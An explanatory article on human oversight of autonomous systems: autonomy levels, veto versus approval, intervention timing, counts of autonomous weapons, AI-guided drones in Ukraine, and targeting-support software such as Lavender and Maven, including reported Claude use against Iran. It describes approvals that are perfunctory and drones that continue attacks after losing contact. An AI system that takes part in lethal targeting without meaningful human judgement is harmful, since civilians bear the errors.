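# Autonomous systems in use today and how people intervene in them

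## What autonomy means and where people can intervene

Autonomous systems are machines and computer programs that carry out tasks without a person directing each step. They include drones that steer themselves to a target, self-driving cars, aircraft autopilots, share-trading programs and software agents that write and run code. People still have a role in nearly all of these systems, such as setting a destination, approving a strike, sitting beside a stop button or reading the logs afterwards. Policymakers often rely on this human oversight to prevent harm, but what it should entail usually goes unspecified, as Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) observe in *Keeping an Eye on AI*.

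### Autonomy belongs to functions

Autonomy is a system's capacity to perform a given function without human input while it does so. A system can therefore be autonomous in one function and not in another. A drone may take off, hold its course, avoid a mast and fly home after losing its radio link, all without a pilot, but release a weapon only when a person presses a button. It is autonomous in navigation but not in firing. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention, though it may have little autonomy in navigation.

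Boulanin (2016), in *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems*, a working paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, prefers this functional approach to grading whole machines by their sophistication. Engineers who grade whole machines class them as automatic, automated or autonomous, but they disagree about where the boundaries lie and have trouble measuring them. Boulanin sorts a weapon system's functions into five areas: moving, maintaining itself (such as by refuelling or detecting faults), working with other machines or people, gathering battlefield intelligence, and using force. Few people object to a weapon that navigates by itself. Boulanin reports that diplomats and experts at the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons increasingly agreed that the serious legal and ethical concern lies with intelligence and force.

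*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a single function into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree.

A car with automatic parking acquires information through cameras and distance sensors. Software analyses it to locate the kerb and the neighbouring cars and to judge whether the gap is long enough. Driver and software share the choice of action. The driver picks the space and starts the manoeuvre, while the software plans the path and the points at which the car changes direction. Motors then turn the wheels and apply the brakes. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) uses automatic parking to show how many points there are at which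 people can intervene. If the driver sees that the car is about to roll onto the soil around a tree, she can stand in front of the tree so that the sensors register an obstacle. She can also instruct the software to turn back at a greater distance for this manoeuvre only, trigger each change of direction herself with a button, or take the wheel and park by hand.

Each stage can be automated to different degrees. The best-known scale, which goes back to work by Sheridan and Verplank in the 1970s, has ten levels and applies mainly to choosing and carrying out an action. At level 1 the person does everything. The computer offers all the options at level 2, a few at level 3, and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time. From level 7 upward it acts without waiting.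 It always reports to the person afterwards at level 7, reports only on request at level 8, reports only when its own rules require it at level 9, and never reports at level 10.

Sheridan later remarked that people had taken these levels more seriously than expected. In a 2012 report that Boulanin cites, the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, called defining levels of autonomy a waste of time and money, arguing that people supervise every such system to some degree and that talk of levels distracts from how people and machines work together. This is a good objection to giving a whole aircraft or vehicle a single number. It is weaker against a scale applied to one function at a time, where the step from level 5 to level 6 marks a definite change.

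### In, on and out of the loop

Debates about weapons mostly use coarser terms. With a human in the loop, the system cannot complete the action until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it or override its decisions. With a human out of the loop, no one can approve, stop or change the action once the system is running. Some systems switch between these arrangements during a single mission.

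Baum and Laux (2026) argue in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that the difference between a person "in the loop" and one "on the loop" is causal, although the image of a loop suggests a difference in how close the person is to the machine. When the person is in the loop, the process produces no output without her contribution. When she is on the loop, the process produces output by default, and she can prevent or alter it. On the ten-level scale, this change falls between levels 5 and 6, where it looks like any other step.

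If the operator falls asleep, a system that needs approval does nothing, while a system that allows a veto goes ahead and fires, brakes or sells. Moving a weapon from approval to veto is therefore a larger step than it looks on the scale.

Even with this correction, the labels describe only one function at a time, but people tend to apply them to the whole machine. Baum and Laux describe a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and performs emergency braking too fast for anyone to correct. The driver is in the loop for the lane change, on the loop for the route, and neither in nor on the loop during emergency braking.

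They also don't show whether anyone exercised judgement. Someone who must sign off on an action is in the loop, even if they sign as a matter of routine. Baum and Laux conclude that signing as a mere formality provides no oversight, and that a well-prepared person on the loop may protect people better than a perfunctory one in it. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) take the same view in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*. This conclusion follows largely from how Baum and Laux define their terms. Only experiments and records can show how often approvers sign without exercising judgement because of automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what it fails to report).

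A supervisor on the loop is there to stop the machine's bad actions, but a long run without incidents does not show whether she would. When she watches closely and rightly leaves the machine alone, the result is the same as if no one had been watching.

### The points of intervention in order of time

It is more informative to ask when a person can act and what happens if she does not.

| Form | When | What the person does | If the person does nothing |
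|---|---|---|---|
| Limits set beforehand | Before the system starts, or between runs | Fixes where, when and on what the system may act | The system works within the existing limits |
| Approval | After the machine has proposed an action | Gives the consent that the action needs | The action does not happen |
| Veto | Before or during an action that is already due | Blocks it | The action goes ahead |
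| Takeover | During operation | Assumes direct control | The machine carries on, or runs its fallback if it has one |
| Help on request | During operation, after the machine has signalled a difficulty | Answers a question or suggests a course | The machine waits or runs its fallback |
| Stopping | During operation | Halts the system | The machine carries on |
| Review afterwards | After the action has taken effect | Reads the record, repairs what she can and changes the system | The same fault can recur |

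Limits set beforehand include a boundary on the map, a list of permitted targets, and a ceiling on the size of a trade. Every design decision constrains what a machine will do later, so Baum and Laux count a constraint as human involvement, rather than just design, only if people can observe how the system behaves in its actual setting and revise the constraint. They class these revisable limits, and review afterwards, as forms of being on the loop, which is broader than the usual sense of a person watching while the machine works.

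Takeover, help and stopping all happen during operation, but they require different things from people. A takeover is the change from machine control to direct human control. Gaube and colleagues distinguish two situations in which oversight may require a takeover. In a handover, the machine has failed or reached the limit of what it can do, and the person must already understand the situation well enough to continue safely. In error detection, the machine may keep operating despite a fault, and the person has to find the fault and then judge whether to override the machine.

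Help on request works only if the machine's software detects that the machine is in difficulty. In remote assistance, a distant person answers the machine's query or suggests a course while the machine keeps control. In remote driving, the person steers and brakes directly, which is closer to a takeover.

Stopping a system seems to be the simplest form of intervention, but it is useful only where standing still is safe, which rules out an aircraft in flight. Herrmann distinguishes an emergency stop, which ends the process, from a temporary interruption. For example, a driver who pauses automatic parking while a group of small children walks past expects the car to finish parking afterwards.

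Review differs from the earlier forms of intervention because it comes too late to change the decision being checked, regardless of how much time has passed. If an office holds back a day's decisions until someone has checked them, the check can still change them. Baum and Laux group this kind of check with live supervision. In the university course that Faas and colleagues followed, eight tutors read the logs of an AI learning assistant after students had used it. Any wrong answer had already reached the student, so the tutors could at most improve later answers.

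### What an intervention needs

A person may hold any of these positions and still be unable to make use of it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns et al., 2024) takes the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk and derives four requirements from it. To reliably avert a harm, a person must have an action available that would avert it (causal power), know that the harm is coming and which action would help (epistemic access), be in a state to choose that action and follow through (self-control), and want to do so (fitting intentions). In plainer words, she needs power, knowledge and willingness, where willingness covers both the motive to act and the capacity to stay focused on the task. The argument is conceptual, and the paper acknowledges that how much of each is enough depends on the setting.

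People lack the power to intervene more often than a control panel suggests. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-option" for a stop button with a broken wire or an objection that the organisation routinely ignores. A button that works but halts an entire production line is a real but unattractive option, so an operator may be unwilling to press it. Similarly, an operator who must write a report each time she overrides the system may let a doubtful output through to avoid explaining herself.

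Reliable knowledge is hardest to get when it comes from the machine being supervised. Baum and Laux distinguish people who could have reached the same judgement independently from people whose judgement rests on what the system shows them. A radiologist who reads the scan herself can have good grounds for disagreeing with the software, but an operator who knows the scene only as symbols the software puts on a screen has much weaker grounds. Meaningful human control is a contested standard for how much understanding and influence people must keep over a weapon's use of force. The dispute over it is largely about knowledge and power in this sense.

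According to Sterz and colleagues, a person who lacks power, knowledge or self-control is not morally responsible for the harm. Organisations may still hold her responsible. Badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so, which Gaube and colleagues count among its worst faults.

Time can defeat someone who meets every other condition. Sterz and colleagues treat time pressure as something that eats away at the rest: a few seconds' warning leaves too little knowledge, and an override that is open for a split second is hardly a power at all. But time differs from willingness or knowledge in that one can add it up:

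time to notice + time to decide + time to act + machine response time < time before harm

Time to notice runs from when the first sign of trouble becomes available to the person until she realises that something is wrong, including any delay in the alarm and any time she spends looking elsewhere. Time to decide covers working out what is happening and choosing a response. Sterz and colleagues accept that this can take almost no time, as when a worker hits a factory robot's stop button by reflex, but a reflex does not help when the right response is not obvious. Time to act is the time it takes to reach the control and operate it. The machine response time runs from the command to its physical effect, so it includes the delay on a radio link and the time a vehicle takes to brake. Time before harm, on the right, runs from the same first sign of trouble until the damage occurs.

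A hypothetical example shows how little time a person may have to intervene. A car parking itself at one metre per second is three metres from a bollard it has failed to detect, so it will hit the bollard in three seconds. A driver standing beside the car notices after one second, decides to act in half a second, and takes 0.4 seconds to press the button on her key. The car stops 0.3 seconds later, after a total of 2.2 seconds, and misses the bollard. If she was looking at her phone and noticed one second later, the total would be 3.2 seconds and the car would hit it. Each of these times varies, so the total has to be shorter than the time available even when people react slowly and failures develop quickly. Meeting that condition on average guarantees little.

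How much time a person has depends on where in the timeline they intervene. They can veto an action until it causes harm or the system stops accepting vetoes, whichever comes first. A system that needs approval waits for the person to finish, but the delay itself may cause harm, as it would if a car asked permission to brake for a pedestrian. An approver with a queue also has limited time for each case. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of two exercises with 41 answers each, or just under 15 seconds an answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this approach ineffective and frustrating.

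When people set limits in advance, their reaction time no longer adds to the delay, because they have already made their decision. A driver cannot correct emergency braking while it happens, but where the manufacturer allows it, she can adjust beforehand how readily the brakes trigger. She then has to foresee the situations in which that setting will matter.

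## How much machines already do without people

Very large numbers of machines already brake, steer, land or search on their own. Weapons that choose and attack a target by themselves are far less common, although some have existed for decades. The size of either group is hard to estimate because published counts use different units: types of system, machines bought, missions completed, or countries that own a system.

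### Automation in civilian use

Cars do many things automatically besides emergency braking. By 2015, most had anti-lock brakes, stability control and air bags, according to *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015), a working paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. More expensive cars could also keep to their lane, avoid collisions and park. Airliners could use automation in every phase of a flight, and software scheduled repairs for a subway.

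A count of every machine that acts without a person would be enormous and useless. Scharre and Horowitz compare a toaster with a landmine. Both work by a simple mechanical switch, and nobody intervenes once they are set, but the harm they can do ranges from burnt bread to death. A useful count therefore has to specify what the machines do and what happens when they go wrong.

Robotaxis, driverless metro trains, autonomous mining trucks, delivery drones, share-trading programs and software agents take over longer stretches of work, but people still make some of the decisions. A passenger chooses where the robotaxi goes, and a trading firm sets the limits within which its program may buy and sell.

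No single unit fits all of these systems. One can measure robotaxis and mining trucks by number of vehicles, driverless metros by kilometres of line, delivery drones by parcels delivered and trading programs by share of orders. Software agents are harder to count, because one program can start a hundred copies and close them within minutes. Fleet size is also a poor measure of how much work people still do. Two companies with a thousand robotaxis each might employ very different numbers of people to answer the cars' requests for help.

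### The 2017 survey of military systems

The baseline for military systems is a dataset that Boulanin and his colleague Maaike Verbruggen compiled for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). By April 2017 it held 381 systems that were in service or under development in 12 countries and had some autonomy in at least one of Boulanin's five functional areas. Boulanin and Verbruggen placed these countries, which include the United States, Russia, China, Israel and South Korea, among the world's largest arms producers.

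The researchers worked largely from open sources, such as industry guides, press releases, newspaper articles, scientific papers and YouTube videos, and also interviewed people. They looked for at least three independent sources on each system. They often could not verify the details, so they used a colour code to grade how reliable the information was.

Only 175 of the 381 systems carried weapons. Another 195 were unarmed, and it was unclear whether the other 11 were armed. Boulanin and Verbruggen included unarmed systems partly because armies might arm them later. Developers had finished 225 of the 381 systems, were still working on 131 and had cancelled 11. The status of the other 14 was unknown.

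Designers had automated movement more often than any other function. Of the 336 systems that could move, 277 could direct their own motion in some way. There were 154 systems with some automated targeting function, 56 that gathered or processed intelligence, 55 that worked with other systems and 42 that monitored or maintained themselves. A system could belong to more than one of these groups. Automated movement and automated targeting mostly occurred in different machines. Of the 277 systems that directed their own motion, 184 were unarmed, while 130 of the 154 with targeting functions were armed.

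Most systems with "autonomous navigation" directed their own motion only by following a series of coordinates that an operator had typed in. Some newer ones, such as the US Navy's MQ-4C Triton surveillance drone, could plan a route, but people still set the speed, altitude and purpose of the flight. Ground vehicles lagged behind aircraft and ships because they meet more obstacles, and most could navigate by themselves only in places that someone had already mapped.

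The 154 systems with targeting functions divide as follows:

- 50 only advised. They could find, track and rank targets, but an operator decided whether to attack.
- 49 could attack without the direct involvement of an operator.
- 31 advised operators, but it was unclear whether they could also attack by themselves.
- 24 were unarmed, apart from one of unclear status, and passed information about targets to people or other weapons.

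Between 49 and 80 of the armed systems in the dataset, or 28 to 46 per cent, could therefore attack by themselves. These percentages do not apply to weapons in general, because Boulanin and Verbruggen searched for systems with automated functions.

The software that chose targets compared sensor readings with a stored description, such as the shape of a tank or the speed and path of a missile. It could recognise only types of target that people had entered in advance, and it made more mistakes in bad weather or against a cluttered background. Robotic sentry guns were the only weapons that used such software to detect people, and they could not distinguish a soldier from a civilian.

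Most of the 49 systems protected ships, bases or vehicles against incoming missiles and rockets, and their crews generally supervised them. The known offensive exceptions were loitering munitions, expendable armed drones that wait over an area before they attack. Boulanin and Verbruggen identified four in service that could find and attack a target by themselves after launch, all of them Israeli: the Harpy, the Harpy NG, the Harop and the Orbiter 1K. Three of the four also had a mode in which an operator stayed involved. Azerbaijan reportedly used that mode when it struck six Armenian military targets with the Harop in April 2016, so a complete list of weapons that can attack by themselves would not show how often armies use them that way.

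The dataset also leaves out some weapons relevant to autonomy. Boulanin and Verbruggen excluded guided missiles, torpedoes and similar munitions because collecting the data would have required a separate study. One of these was the British Dual-Mode Brimstone, a missile that can search an assigned area for armoured vehicles and attack those it finds. They also excluded loitering munitions that could stay in the air for 30 minutes or less, such as the American Switchblade.

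### Thirty countries or eighty-nine

In 2015, Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries with defensive systems that could fire by themselves under human supervision. In 2017, Boulanin and Verbruggen found automatic air defence systems in at least 89 countries, and 63 of those countries had more than one type.

The number of countries with these systems probably did not triple in two years. Scharre and Horowitz counted systems with a supervised automatic mode that defend bases and vehicles against attacks too fast for people to respond to. Boulanin and Verbruggen's category covers air defence more broadly, from guns that protect a single ship to missiles that protect a city, and their map of owners includes systems they call semi-automatic. Neither figure shows how many individual weapons a country has or how often its crews switch on the automatic mode.

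The two studies differ more sharply over what an autonomous weapon is. In 2015 Scharre and Horowitz saw few, if any, obvious examples. They argued that a definition covering large numbers of existing weapons is almost certainly wrong, because people who worry about autonomous weapons are usually thinking of future ones. But a survey of existing weapons will find almost none if the term is defined to mean something that mostly does not exist yet. By the usual definition, which depends only on what a weapon does once activated, the 49 systems in the SIPRI dataset are autonomous weapon systems, at least while they are in automatic mode.

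### AI-guided drones in Ukraine

The SIPRI dataset's 12 countries did not include Ukraine, but many of the newer figures come from Ukraine. In 2024 its forces began buying 10,000 drones with artificial intelligence (AI) on board, according to Kateryna Bondar's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Ukraine built nearly 2 million drones that year, so these made up about one in 200.

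According to Bondar in Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones* (2025), the 10,000 were only the drones that definitely used AI guidance, and the total could be much higher. A person picks the target for these drones. Terminal guidance, software that steers a drone or missile through the last part of its flight, then covers the final 100 to 1,000 metres. The other drones needed a pilot all the way to impact.

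Bondar also estimated that the Ukrainian military wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025, or about a million. The government had announced no such target. Her estimate is evidence of what the military hoped to buy, not of how many such drones were delivered.

By August 2026 more than 70 systems with AI or computer vision were helping Ukraine's forces to strike targets, and more than 200 Ukrainian companies were making AI-equipped drones, according to defence ministry figures in UNN's *More than 70 artificial intelligence systems help the Defense Forces strike targets*. The state's online marketplace for military equipment listed 46 AI products. These figures cover products and firms, so they don't show how many drones use the technology. Any one of the 70 systems might be on a hundred drones or a hundred thousand. The ministry also said it wanted such technology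 on all its front-line drones, which implies that some still lacked it. In November 2026 Mother Jones reported that "many" drones in the war had software that takes control for the last 500 metres, but it gave no number.

Ukraine's procurement agency ordered four times as many drones of all kinds in 2026 as in the whole of 2025, according to UA.News' *The Ukrainian Ministry of Defense has increased its drone purchases by 300%* (2026). Orders for first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot flies through an on-board camera, rose by 54 per cent, so orders for other types must have more than quadrupled. The agency gave no absolute numbers and did not separate drones with AI from those without it, so the increase cannot be used to update the one-in-200 figure.

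Software also does much of the watching and listening. OBOZ.UA's *Украина расширяет применение ИИ на фронте* ("Ukraine expands its use of AI at the front") reported that, according to the ministry, a program trained on 5 million battlefield images finds 70 per cent of the enemy equipment that appears in drone video and takes about 2.2 seconds per target. The ministry said that a person makes the final decision on the target and the strike. The 70 per cent figure doesn't measure how often the program mistakes something else for enemy equipment, which an operator would need to know before relying on the program.

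Another system, Zvook, uses microphones to recognise drones by their sound. It covers roughly 20,000 square kilometres and sends its results to the army's shared battlefield map within 12 seconds, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*.

### Ground robots

Ukrainian forces completed 7,511 missions with ground robots in January 2026, 7,960 in February and 9,072 in March, according to defence ministry figures in *Defence Forces complete over 100,000 missions using ground drones* (2026), a report by the news site Censor.NET. The total for the quarter was 24,543. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy had spoken of more than 22,000. Forces completed 19,969 missions in July and a record 31,398 in October, or about a thousand a day that month, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*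 (2026).

The great majority of these missions carry supplies. Drones have made the area near the front too dangerous for ordinary vehicles, so robots do this work and also bring back the wounded. A smaller number of missions lay or clear mines, scout, launch drones or attack. By late August the ministry had signed contracts for more than 22,000 ground robots in 2026, almost twice as many as in all of 2025.

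People apparently drive most of these robots by remote control. The evidence is indirect, because the monthly totals do not separate remote-controlled missions from autonomous ones. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. CSIS describes this as the first fully unmanned operation, but people operated the robots remotely. The same study found that Ukrainian companies had barely begun to explore autonomous ground navigation.

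In April 2026 Zelenskyy announced that drones and ground robots had captured a Russian position, again without infantry. The Decoder cautioned that "unmanned" does not mean "autonomous", noting that the robots at Lyptsi were remotely controlled. The caution is reasonable, but the Lyptsi example was by then more than a year old. Some robots may since have begun to follow a track by themselves for part of a supply run, which a count of missions would not show.

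### The main uses side by side

The table shows what machines do and what people still do in several of these uses. The figures in the fourth column are not comparable with one another.

| Task | What the machine does | What the person still does | Scale | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a car stable and protecting its occupants | Corrects skids, inflates air bags | Drives | Most cars by 2015 | Scharre and Horowitz |
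| Flying an airliner | Can automate much of the flying | Supervises and flies when needed | Automation available in every phase of flight by 2015 | Scharre and Horowitz |
| Defending against missiles and rockets | Detects, tracks and ranks threats; fires in automatic mode | Activates the system, supervises it and can stop it | Automatic air defence in at least 89 countries in 2017 | Boulanin |
| Attacking radars with loitering munitions | Searches an area and attacks a matching target | Sets the area and the type of target before launch | Four systems in service in 2017 | Boulanin |
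| Striking with an AI-guided drone in Ukraine | Steers through the final approach | Selects the target | 10,000 of nearly 2 million drones in 2024 | CSIS |
| Listening for drones in Ukraine | Recognises drones by sound and reports them | Decides how to respond | About 20,000 square kilometres | The Decoder |
| Carrying supplies with ground robots in Ukraine | Transports the load | Apparently drives by remote control in most cases | Most of 31,398 missions in October 2026 | Kyiv Independent |

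### Why the counts mislead

Loose use of the word "autonomous" makes it harder to tell how much machines do without people. When CSIS studied Ukraine's forces, the country had no legal definition of autonomy, and Ukrainian sources often called any machine without a crew autonomous. That usage puts a supply robot with a remote driver in the same category as a drone that reaches its target after losing contact with its pilot.

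Casualty figures can also combine drones that steer themselves with drones that people steer. Drone strikes caused more than 80 per cent of the 1,390 civilian casualties in Sudan in the first half of 2026, according to a United Nations report cited by Mother Jones. Only some of the drones were semi-autonomous, but the percentage covers all of them, so it does not measure how many people were hurt by a drone that was steering itself.

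Sellers have an interest in making their products sound more capable than they are. The "autonomous navigation" that turned out to mean a list of coordinates is a mild example. The founder of Griselda, a Ukrainian program that transcribes and analyses intercepted messages, says it replaces 99 per cent of the human work involved, but The Decoder notes that nobody has independently verified this figure. Some products are on offer before they work. In early 2024, according to Breaking Defense, Ukrainian makers were still only promising AI that could guide a small drone to its target, and Russia had apparently abandoned a similar feature on its Lancet drone.

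Advertising can also make a count too low. Boulanin and Verbruggen suspected they had missed many systems that monitor their own faults, because sales brochures and newspapers rarely mention such a dull function.

Armies keep the most important details secret. Boulanin and Verbruggen could not find out how some missiles choose between several targets, because that information is classified. They also could not compare air defence systems in detail, because they found too little information on the rules that crews follow. Ukrainian developers encrypt their drones' software so that Russian engineers cannot copy it from a captured drone, but this also prevents outsiders from checking what the software does.

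Official counts from one government can differ. By mid-September 2026 Ukrainian drone units had struck more than 3,000 Russian ground robots since the start of the year, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *More than 3,000 russian UGVs struck by drones* (2026). By late November the figure had passed 4,000. Yet Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, pointed out that the Ukrainian General Staff's total for the whole period since 2022 was only 3,213. The ministry may count every robot hit, while the General Staff counts only those destroyed. Drones may also have hit some robots more than once.

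Rewards can affect the figures too. Ukrainian units earn points for each successful ground-robot mission they log, and they can exchange the points for equipment. The fourfold rise between January and October is probably mostly real, since the ministry was buying large numbers of robots over the same period. But the points also give units a good reason to log every mission, so better record-keeping may account for some of the increase.

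Figures about AI also go out of date quickly. In April 2026 The Decoder reported that no system on the Ukrainian battlefield could find, select and attack targets by itself, but its source was the CSIS study from March 2025. In September 2026 an expert interviewed for UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* said an operator could guide a drone to the area of a target, where it would search for and identify the target by itself, even without contact with the operator. But he thought it too early to speak of fully autonomous weapons, because a drone might go wrong on a long flight and endanger civilians or its own side. His account does not establish how many such drones were in use. A drone that went on to attack without human approval would meet the usual definition of an autonomous weapon system, even though a person had chosen the area.

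A small addition can move a weapon from one category to another. In October 2026 the Ukrainian company TAF Industries announced that it had fitted an AI module to its Kolibri 10 FPV drone (UA.News, *Ukrainian Kolibri FPV drones have been equipped with an artificial intelligence module*). The module detects possible targets, recognises different classes of vehicle and marks them on the pilot's screen. Once the pilot confirms the attack, the drone flies to the target by itself, whereas without the module the pilot has to steer until impact. The company says the drone continues even if jamming cuts the connection, in which case the pilot may have no way to call off the attack.

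Such modules are cheap and easy to move between machines. The Decoder gives a price of $50 to $100 for one already in mass production, and CSIS describes others that work on small drones, long-range drones and gun turrets on ground vehicles. The Kolibri's module already detects, recognises and homes in on targets. If a later version of its software attacked without waiting for the pilot's confirmation, the drone would become an autonomous weapon system but look the same from the outside.

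## Human approval of targets that software proposes

When a pilot confirms a target that a Kolibri drone has marked on her screen, she approves one attack on something she can see. Armies also use software much earlier, to search through intelligence and propose targets. A human is in the loop here too, but the officer may approve these targets long before anyone fires.

Software that only proposes targets is a decision-support system. It produces a name, a location or a ranked list but, unlike an autonomous weapon system, cannot attack. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) covers decision support but not autonomous weapons, for which the organisation wants a separate treaty. Even a treaty that banned every autonomous weapon would not cover software that only proposes targets. Fortune (2024) pointed out that coverage of AI in warfare had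 focused on "Terminator-style" weapons, although Israel's reported use of software to choose whom to bomb had shown another danger.

Whether human approval makes these systems different from autonomous weapons depends on what the approving officer does. If the officer accepts every proposal, the strikes are the same as an autonomous weapon would carry out, but the process takes longer. Human Rights Watch calls such decisions "de facto automated".

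### The targeting chain

Targeting procedures vary between armies, but a planned strike on a building goes through roughly these steps. In this hypothetical example, the building is a warehouse that may contain missiles.

1. Collect. Satellites, drones and listening posts gather images and signals. People decide where to point them, and software sorts what comes back.
2. Detect. Software picks out patterns it has learned to recognise, such as launch vehicles parked beside the warehouse. Analysts can confirm or discard them.
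3. Nominate. An analyst or a program puts the warehouse on a list of possible targets, and software may rank it against the others.
4. Check. Analysts find out whether the building is still a warehouse, whether it still contains missiles and how old the pictures are. Software can retrieve files and flag contradictions.
5. Weigh civilian harm. Software can estimate how many people a particular bomb would endanger. A person has to judge whether that harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage.
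6. Approve. A commander with the authority to order the strike accepts or rejects it. This is where a named person decides.
7. Strike. A crew launches the weapon, and software usually guides it.

According to War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, decision-support systems combine intelligence and then nominate and rank targets, so they do much of the work in the first three steps. They increasingly help with the next two. The commander at step 6 therefore decides using a file that other people and programs have compiled. If the file describes a school as a warehouse, she can apply the law of war carefully and still approve an attack on a school. Human Rights Watch makes the same point about officers who apply the law to an account of the situation that they cannot check.

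### Lavender and the Gospel

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reportedly used two such systems in the war in Gaza that began in October 2023. According to Common Dreams, the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposes buildings as targets, dozens of them in a day, and Lavender marks people. Both descriptions come from the Israeli sister publications +972 Magazine and Local Call. According to The Conversation, they described the Gospel as generating targets "almost automatically". They also described a third system, Where's Daddy?, which alerted the army when people marked by Lavender returned home.

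Interest in speeding up approval began before the war. In 2021 the head of the Israeli intelligence unit 8200 published a book under a pen name proposing a machine that could generate thousands of targets. It would remove what he called a "human bottleneck". An extract in AllSides' *‘Lavender’* (2024) shows that he meant the time people take both to find targets and to approve them.

The journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for the report on Lavender, which appeared in April 2024. Early in the war, according to the passage quoted by Longreads (2024), the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without thoroughly checking why it had listed someone or looking at the raw intelligence. One officer normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. The officers knew the system made errors in about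 10 per cent of cases and occasionally marked people with only a loose connection to militant groups. Lavender identified 37,000 potential targets, according to Guardian figures cited in Nover's *Israel’s lethal AI*.

If the error rate held for the whole list, the software wrongly marked about 3,700 of those people. Checking that a target is male would remove any women among them but leave every man the software had mistaken for a militant.

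The IDF disputes this account. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), it confirmed that its intelligence officers use AI but said the output is only advisory and humans make the key decisions. Nover notes that the army did not deny that Lavender exists. According to Sumability's digest of the coverage, *Questions Raised Over Israel's Use of AI in Gaza Bombing Campaign*, the army denied using AI to identify terrorists and said it reviews targets carefully before a strike.

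These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Lavender's output could have been advisory and humans could have made every decision, even if they spent only 20 seconds on each. The accounts differ on how carefully officers reviewed the targets, and the public evidence on that is limited. The 20-second figure comes from one anonymous officer, who was describing his or her own practice early in the war. Neither that figure nor the 10 per cent error rate applies to the Gospel. Still, the officers' accounts deserve some weight, because they had used the system themselves and what they described reflects badly on them. The army's logs of who approved which target, and when, could settle how carefully the targets were reviewed.

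### The Maven Smart System

The main American system is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir develops for the Pentagon. It grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017. Users can identify targets, compare ways of responding and follow the results in one interface, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026).

Maven helps with nearly every step around the approval of a target. According to Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, it combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into a common picture of the battlefield in the 2026 war with Iran. It also identified the unit best placed to strike each target and generated plans that covered the direction of attack and the munitions (Arms Control Association, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*).

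Use of Maven is spreading. It processes about 6 million pages of text a day, and about 5,500 Marines used it in one month in the summer of 2026, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). A licence agreement dated 1 October then opened it to every Marine command. Many of these users never choose a target. The Marines also file their routine situation reports through Maven.

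Pentagon officials insist that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself and that commanders decide on strikes, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the Iran campaign, also said that humans keep the final authority over what to attack and when. These statements describe approval before action, but not what a commander sees or how long she spends on each target.

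Maven generated and prioritised targets during the war, according to a Washington Post report cited in The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. The Pentagon's statement is consistent with that report if its word "select" means making the final choice. But a commander with 50 ranked proposals and time to consider ten will probably start at the top, so the ranking affects which buildings she attacks even though she approves every strike.

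The available accuracy figures are old, and later versions of Maven may do better. Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. Air Force Times takes these figures from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. They measure how well the system recognises objects, not the share of approved targets that turn out to be wrong. They suggest that analysts had good reason at the time to look at the pictures themselves.

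Evidence about the effect on civilians is also limited. In *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) examined early American use of AI targeting in Somalia. Civilian harm rose after the military introduced the technology, and he found no evidence that the technology had reduced it. The timing alone does not show that the software caused the rise, because the number of strikes or the rules for them may also have changed. But the rise is evidence against the claim that AI had already made targeting safer.

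### AI in the war with Iran

The United States began its air campaign, Operation Epic Fury, on 28 February 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Defense Department officials told reporters that they had used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours, Terrill writes. The military's wide use of AI in targeting is therefore well established, because the officials responsible have described it themselves and credit it with much of the campaign's speed.

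Claude's role is less certain. Claude is a large language model, a program that reads and writes text, made by the American company Anthropic. Human Rights Watch says US forces reportedly used a version built into Maven to identify priority targets and help choose munitions. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. That is close to the number of targets struck, but they may not have been the same ones, since planners had been preparing targets in Iran for years.

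### The strike on the school in Minab

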